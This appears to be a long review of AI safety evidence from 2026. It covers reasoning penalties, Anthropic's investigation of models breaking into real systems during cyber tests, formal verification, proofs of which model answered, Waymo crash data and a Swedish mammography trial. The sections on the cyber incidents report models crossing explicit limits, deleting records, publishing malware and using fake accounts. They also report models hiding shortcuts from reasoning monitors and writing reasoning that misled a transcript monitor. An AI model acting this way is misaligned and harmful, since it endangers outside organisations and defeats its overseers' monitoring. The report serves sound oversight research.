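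A model can learn to leave a shortcut out of its reasoning without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns one point for success, while a shortcut always earns the point. A penalty takes away half a point if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. On average, an honest attempt then earns 0.3 points, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. Training strengthens whatever earns most, so it favours the unmentioned shortcut. The penalty would work as intended only if the grader could recognise the shortcut in the solution itself.

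Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the change. It also makes Anthropic's accidental leak of reasoning to its own graders more worrying, although nobody has shown that the leak had the same effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

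Avoiding this mistake may not be enough to keep written reasoning useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers can also be late to notice changes that make monitoring harder. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

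### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and disclosed a fourth incident in September.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could in fact reach the internet. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither had noticed.

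Other precautions depended on this false assumption. Anthropic runs such tests without its usual safeguards to measure what a model can do, and considers this safe only if the environment is properly contained. Its instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the hidden text. One wrong setting therefore exposed outside organisations to models that had been instructed to attack a target and were running without the usual safeguards.

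| Model | What it did | How it described its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and in one run deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
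| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation | Its time ran out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | A simulation, until it changed its mind | It stopped by itself |

The early Opus 4.6 is the least worrying of these. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the task going.

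Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and took about a day to find three incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

An AI agent had done much of the searching, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included the January incident with Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

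This is much better evidence than the July search, but its strength depends on how often the search misses an incident. The search found all four known incidents, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. It could estimate the miss rate better by hiding invented incidents of many kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

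### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet, so they believed, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the systems were simulated.

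By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. The open connection was still the immediate cause, but the company now thought the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

Several experiments on Mythos 5 support the change. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

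Anthropic also edited the record to make the target look more real, then replayed the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The edits raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the edits. When told plainly that the target was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the malicious software by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

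These replays are also relevant to the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5's written comments about its surroundings changed a great deal while its actions hardly changed, so counting written suspicions may be a poor way to judge what drives a model's behaviour.

When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Instructions given at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore have much less effect than a short test would suggest.

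Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut that share to zero.

The experiments also weakened the July report's cautious suggestion that more advanced models might respond better. Anthropic had made the suggestion because only its newest model, the internal one, stopped when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome was probably luck.

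Anthropic used AI graders for much of this work, and the replays could not fully reproduce the original conditions. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than any single percentage. That seems right, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient should shift the scores of both versions about equally.

The investigation also found that alignment tests had failed to prevent Anthropic from releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without early forms of the tasks that teach a model when to stop. Anthropic had also trained a version with those tasks. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake and says it won't accept such a compromise with more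 powerful models. Cheng noted in November that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, had no goal for alignment.

### The incidents at OpenAI and the UK institute

A faulty setting can't explain all of the summer's incidents. Anthropic's models already had an open way out of their test environment, but OpenAI had isolated its own, and its models got out by using a previously unknown flaw. According to Willison (2026), the model that reached Hugging Face was looking for the solutions to the benchmark it was working on.

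Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers at the UK institute (AISI) had opened the connection on purpose. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July, after Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests but before it announced why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

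In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious changes to a software project whose developer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for their approval. It continued after another developer warned that the code was malicious. Nobody approved the changes, and AISI found no actual harm. Anthropic judged the case about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier publication of malicious software.

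Here too the testers had made mistakes, and some of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended because the instructions put a necessary part of the network off limits. In seven of the ten runs in which Mythos 5 received such instructions, it tried to attack the forbidden part. The false belief about internet access that Anthropic emphasised in July can't excuse this behaviour, because the model tried to cross explicit limits.

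Anthropic also tried to reproduce a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in a simulation. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more willing to attack outsiders, though it doesn't establish what went wrong in OpenAI's models.

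### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic based two more tests on the incidents. One is a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within its permitted limits. The other is programming work that cannot be finished without crossing the boundary of a sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to cross the boundary in the programming work.

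| Model | Harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on both tests. It never tried to cross the boundary in the programming work, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs, so either score alone would be misleading. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own chart gives a higher figure for Sonnet 4.6.

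In the hacking exercise, models did severe harm only when they had written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic therefore can't tell how much of the 33% reflects a willingness to harm real people. It also warns that the rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour.

Mythos 5 was also the most aggressive model in AISI's tests, and newer models again did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

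Anthropic's replays of the real incidents give some support to the training explanation. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 had been about to commit to its attack, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 100%. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 at that point whether the systems were real, it answered yes about 65% of the time, more often than any other model. A model that behaved well only because it suspected a test would be more likely to call them fake.

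This support is limited, however. Each replay tested only a single step, in which a model continued a record of another model's actions, and Opus 5 almost never held back in the replay of the internal model's incident. Anthropic also did not include Mythos 5.2 in the replays, so either explanation could still account for that model's score of 3.1%. Future scores on these scenarios may be harder to interpret, because Anthropic has made the scenarios standard in its pre-release tests and is training its models on similar impossible tasks.

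### How often would this happen in ordinary use?

The incidents don't establish an overall rate. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 went outside the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The second rate is about 5,000 times the first, mostly because they count different things. Anthropic's total covers many models and exercises, including runs in which the model had no reason to look outside. AISI's covers one unusually aggressive model with an open internet connection and, in some runs, an impossible task.

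Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running. It checked those safeguards against the three incidents it had studied closely. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A filter on risky actions in Anthropic's programming product would have stopped two, but in the third it would have blocked only 7% of the internal model's actions.

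A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Mythos 5 wrote plenty of reasoning that misled the monitor, whereas in Google's training run the reasoning became less useful because the model left things out.

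The programming test also gives some reason for caution about ordinary use. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of those runs, although nobody had asked it to hack anything. Ordinary users sometimes set impossible tasks without realising it, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise. To estimate the rate, it could randomly sample ordinary sessions in which a model works by itself, count the attempts to cross a boundary, and publish the number of sessions along with how often its reviewers miss an attempt.

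## Mathematical proofs about software and AI models

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those an attacker hasn't thought of yet, whereas even millions of test runs cover only the inputs that somebody tried. In 2026, AI made such proofs about software much easier to produce, but nobody has proved that a large language model is safe.

### How a proof about a program works

Engineers call this kind of proof formal verification. They write a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. They then prove that the model meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks every step of the proof.

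Take a function that returns the last item in a list. Computers usually number positions from 0, so a list *a* with *n* items has positions 0 to *n* − 1, and the function is simply

return *a*[*n* − 1]

A tester who tries lists of 1, 5 and 1,000 items will find nothing wrong. Suppose the specification is that, for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards, the function reads a position *p* only if 0 ≤ *p* < *n*. The proof then fails at *n* = 0, because the function reads position −1 of an empty list. In some programming languages, a mistake like this can expose whatever sits in the neighbouring memory. The repaired function is

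if *n* = 0, return nothing; otherwise, return *a*[*n* − 1]

The proof now has two cases. If *n* is 0, the function reads nothing. If *n* is 1 or more, it reads position *n* − 1, which is at least 0 and less than *n*. These cases cover every possible length, so the function never reads outside the list.

The same specification would accept a function that returned the first item by mistake, because it only restricts where the function reads. The proof would also offer no protection if another part of the program could shorten the list just after the function checked its length, since the model assumes that nothing else is running. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress both gaps. A proof checker can't verify that the model matches the real program or that the specification matches what people want.

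### From one kernel to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Few companies could pay for that much work on ordinary software.

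In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned what each test checked for into a property that had to hold for all inputs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

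EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). The proofs apply when the program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux, and has all its code in one file. Testing could never cover every possible input, because the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits.

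Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. But people still have to trust the checker, the specification and the model of the machine.

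EconoTimes reports that the project took a few weeks, but comparing this with seL4's 20 person-years overstates the progress. The seL4 engineers proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, while Claude proved only that certain test programs don't crash. An image decompression library could meet that weaker standard and still return the wrong picture every time. The project could also take its specifications from existing tests, whereas seL4's required years of expert work.

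The proofs also may not cover the software that people run. Most computers don't use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the x86 design is much more widely used and harder to model, and describes a first complete proof for one x86 program. Where Claude had to fix a bug to finish a proof, the proof applies to the repaired code, not to the copies people have already installed. Finding these bugs may be the project's most immediate benefit. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds that fuzz testing had missed, including a serious memory error in libexpat.

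OpenNET also describes an experiment that shows why a verified program still needs tests. Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The two interpreters gave the same result for 99.95% of the programs and different results for about 850. All the differences were known edge cases, but the proof had not ruled them out.

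A Google project applied proofs to software closer to what people use every day. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the unmodified machine code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A team of experts could review those 26,000 lines, though it would be a lot of work.

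### Why nobody can prove a chatbot safe

The first obstacle is specifying what to prove. In the list example, a violation was a number outside a range. "Never give a harmful answer" has no such definition, because the same explanation of a toxin might help a doctor or a poisoner. A company could forbid the exact wording of particular instructions, but the rule would not cover a paraphrase. It could define "harmful" precisely as whatever its classifier blocks, but the definition would then include every mistake the classifier makes.

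Harm also happens outside the computer, so proving that an answer can't help someone make a biological weapon would require a model of the reader's skills, the laboratory and the pathogen. Biologists don't have such a model, and even the 2025 laboratory trial left AI's effect on novices unclear.

Size is another problem. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has 400 billion weights. An engineer can say what each of seL4's 8,700 lines is for, but nobody can do this for each of Maverick's weights. Researchers have proved properties of much smaller networks, such as that a slight change in an image's brightness won't change the label a network gives it, but such proofs don't establish whether the label was right.

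Companies could already prove useful things about the ordinary software around a model, though. For example, Anthropic might specify that no answer leaves its servers until a classifier has approved it. An attempt to prove this should have failed because of the flag that turned off blocking on the contractors' platforms, which would have exposed the gap, but only if the engineers had remembered to include those platforms in their mathematical model of the software.

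### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a way to extend proof from software to the effects of AI on the world. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

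Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. The world model would contain the equations for electrical flow and a range of possible demand, and the specification might be that no line ever carries more than its limit. The proof could establish that an overload never happens, or only that its probability is below one in a million a year. The AI could submit each plan with a proof, and a small checker would reject any plan whose proof failed, so nobody would have to prove anything about the inside of a huge neural network. Chaudhuri and colleagues use a similar arrangement for software, accepting an agent's proof only if the checker approves it against a specification that people have reviewed.

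Critics object that such a guarantee applies only to the world model. If the model omits something important, such as operators who override the controller during a storm, the grid can still fail even if the proof is correct. The problem is much worse for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious, using wide ranges instead of exact predictions, and that engineers already trust imperfect models when they design bridges and aircraft. This is a good answer for a power grid, but any range wide enough to include everything a chatbot's users might do would probably also include disasters, in which case a proof could not rule them out.

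The projects of 2026 have considerably weakened another objection, that the proofs would be too expensive. But Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, think the hard part is now writing the specification and the model, where AI is much less reliable. They cite tests in which AI-written specifications for real systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

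They also give an example of how this can go wrong. Researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. When the tool translated the claim for the proof checker, it made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An AI that wrote both the safety specification and the proof could make the same kind of mistake about a power grid.

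Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but does not feel confident in a system just because someone says it has been formally verified, since such systems can still have bugs. Guaranteed Safe AI looks most promising for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already understand well. It offers much less to companies whose main product is a general chatbot.

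### Proving which model answered

Proving that a model did one calculation correctly is much easier than proving that it will behave well on every input. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular reply came from a particular set of weights. Customers normally can't check this, so they might not notice if a company substituted a cheaper model or an attacker altered the replies.

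The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. In practice, nobody can find different weights with the same fingerprint.
2. A user sends a request and receives a reply.
3. The provider computes a proof that the committed weights produced that reply.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, without seeing the weights.

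The fourth step works even though the user can neither see the weights nor repeat the calculation. Roughly, the provider encodes a record of the whole calculation so that an error anywhere would spread through much of the record. The checker then inspects a few unpredictable places. If a false record were wrong in at least half of its places, 100 random checks would miss the error with probability at most 2^−100, which is practically zero. Further mathematics keeps the inspected places from revealing anything about the weights.

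Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and that it covers roughly 16 million requests. A single high-end graphics processor (GPU) proves about 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Each proof is nearly 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

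Even so, proving a reply takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a sample, because FlashProve can produce proofs after the replies have gone out. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If a provider secretly used another model for 5% of its replies, and customers demanded proofs for 60 replies chosen at random afterwards, they would catch it with probability

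1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Other methods require less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which a checker can compare with those from its own run of the model. But the checker needs the model's weights, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs secret.

FlashProve isn't ready for the products people use. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that each request is limited to 1,024 tokens of context, far too few for an agent that works for hours. Anthropic used a proof checker to verify the protocol's main security guarantees but, according to Pogorelec, doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy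 the system at Anthropic or any other lab.

A mature version would help establish whether a test result holds for the system in use, which is one of the main questions about any safety claim. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes how an auditor could check that the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated. A mature version might also have settled the dispute over Google's updated Deep Think. If Google had published a fingerprint of Gemini 3 Pro and attached proofs to Deep Think's answers, anyone could have checked whether the update ran on the older model.

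However, matching weights don't guarantee that the same safeguards are in place. While Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms, a proof of the model's identity would still have been valid for every reply, because the classifiers were outside the model. Such a proof also can't make up for a poor test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects an alignment test has the same weights, and therefore the same fingerprint, during the test and afterwards.

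## Measured outcomes in self-driving cars and breast screening

A proof about software depends on the accuracy of its mathematical model, so it can miss harm from causes that nobody thought to model. A count of injuries includes that harm. Researchers have made such counts for two AI systems that the public already uses, driverless taxis and software that helps radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast).

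### How far a car has to drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If self-driving cars cover *n* miles without a death, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their death rate at 3/*n*. This bound matches the human rate when

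3/*n* = 1.09 / 100,000,000

which gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

A clean record of that length shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Showing that they are slightly better takes far longer, because the two rates are hard to tell apart. More common events need much less driving:

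| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show before release, by test driving alone, that their cars were safe. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had used a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection hardly affects the figures for deaths. The figure of 275 million miles comes from a formula for zero deaths that doesn't use the approximation, and a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles, enough for the approximation to work.

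Kalra and Paddock also warned that the human benchmark was changing, since drivers' death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, with no improvement.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs thousands of cars, so it has collected miles much faster than RAND's hypothetical fleet. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries, which are much more common.

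*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites, and it covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Kusano and colleagues found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers.

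Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. The human figures come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. It counts every crash, regardless of fault, and includes injuries to anyone involved.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
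|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human crash rate as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The smaller benefit in rear-end crashes makes sense, because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

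Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires operators to report every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury, and can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. Waymo publishes the case numbers so anyone can check its counts against the regulator's records. It takes the severity of the worst injuries from police reports, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Because only three crashes were recorded as serious, a few missing reports would matter. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 90%.

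Data on crash types and insurance claims also support the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, so it doesn't need mileage data from the companies. This method can't establish how often the cars crash, but the mix is consistent with the large reductions at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

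### Is the comparison fair?

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. That estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, where doing so would probably make its reductions larger.

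It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo with. Waymo's comparison group includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars without modern safety features. That group is appropriate for measuring Waymo's effect on the roads as they are, which Waymo says is its aim. But a city choosing between Waymo and ordinary taxis would want to know how sober professional drivers do, and Waymo says this can't be determined from public data. The insurance study partly fills the gap by comparing Waymo with people driving recent car models, and Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

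Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its main cities also get little snow, and its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Empty trips can't explain much of the benefit, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Waymo also pools crash data from every version of its software and hardware since driverless service began. In an older calculation on its site, Waymo counted 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the present total leaves 46 in the next 200.2 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The newer cars may therefore crash about half as often, though Waymo may also have changed its counting rules or driven in easier places. A pooled rate would be equally slow to show that a new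 version was worse. It would barely change if the latest update had doubled the crash rate over only 5 million miles.

Waymo relies on its safety case for new versions. Before a release, it tests the new configuration against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving and the surrounding operations. It then uses the crash data to check whether this process works. Outside auditors examined one part of those operations, the remote assistance programme, in which people respond to requests from cars in unusual situations. They found that the programme followed the industry's best practices.

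### Recalls and a freeway ban

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that hurts no one. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo told NHTSA that a software update had reached all of them by 17 November. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date, and in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

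One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An audit of whether the assistance programme follows good practice doesn't measure how often assistants make such mistakes.

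That same month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. A car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a defect that its maker can fix, so the low injury rate doesn't show whether the car should have avoided this crash.

The crash figures also cover only surface streets, and Waymo's most serious recent problems were on freeways. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return. Waymo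 stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once before in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem and knew of no collisions or injuries from it, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). California therefore acted on near misses rather than waiting for the injury rate to rise. That was reasonable, since Waymo had too few freeway miles for a comparison and a car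 in a construction zone can kill a worker.

### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can randomly assign women to AI or standard care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main result of a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022.

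In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. An earlier analysis found that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The researchers' main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. The results were:

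| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

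It was designed to answer a different question, whether AI is acceptably close to standard care or better. Researchers call this a non-inferiority trial. They choose in advance the largest worsening they would tolerate, here a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, and the new method passes if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin:

1. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88.
2. The upper end of its confidence interval was 1.18.
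3. The margin was 1.20, so AI passed, though narrowly.

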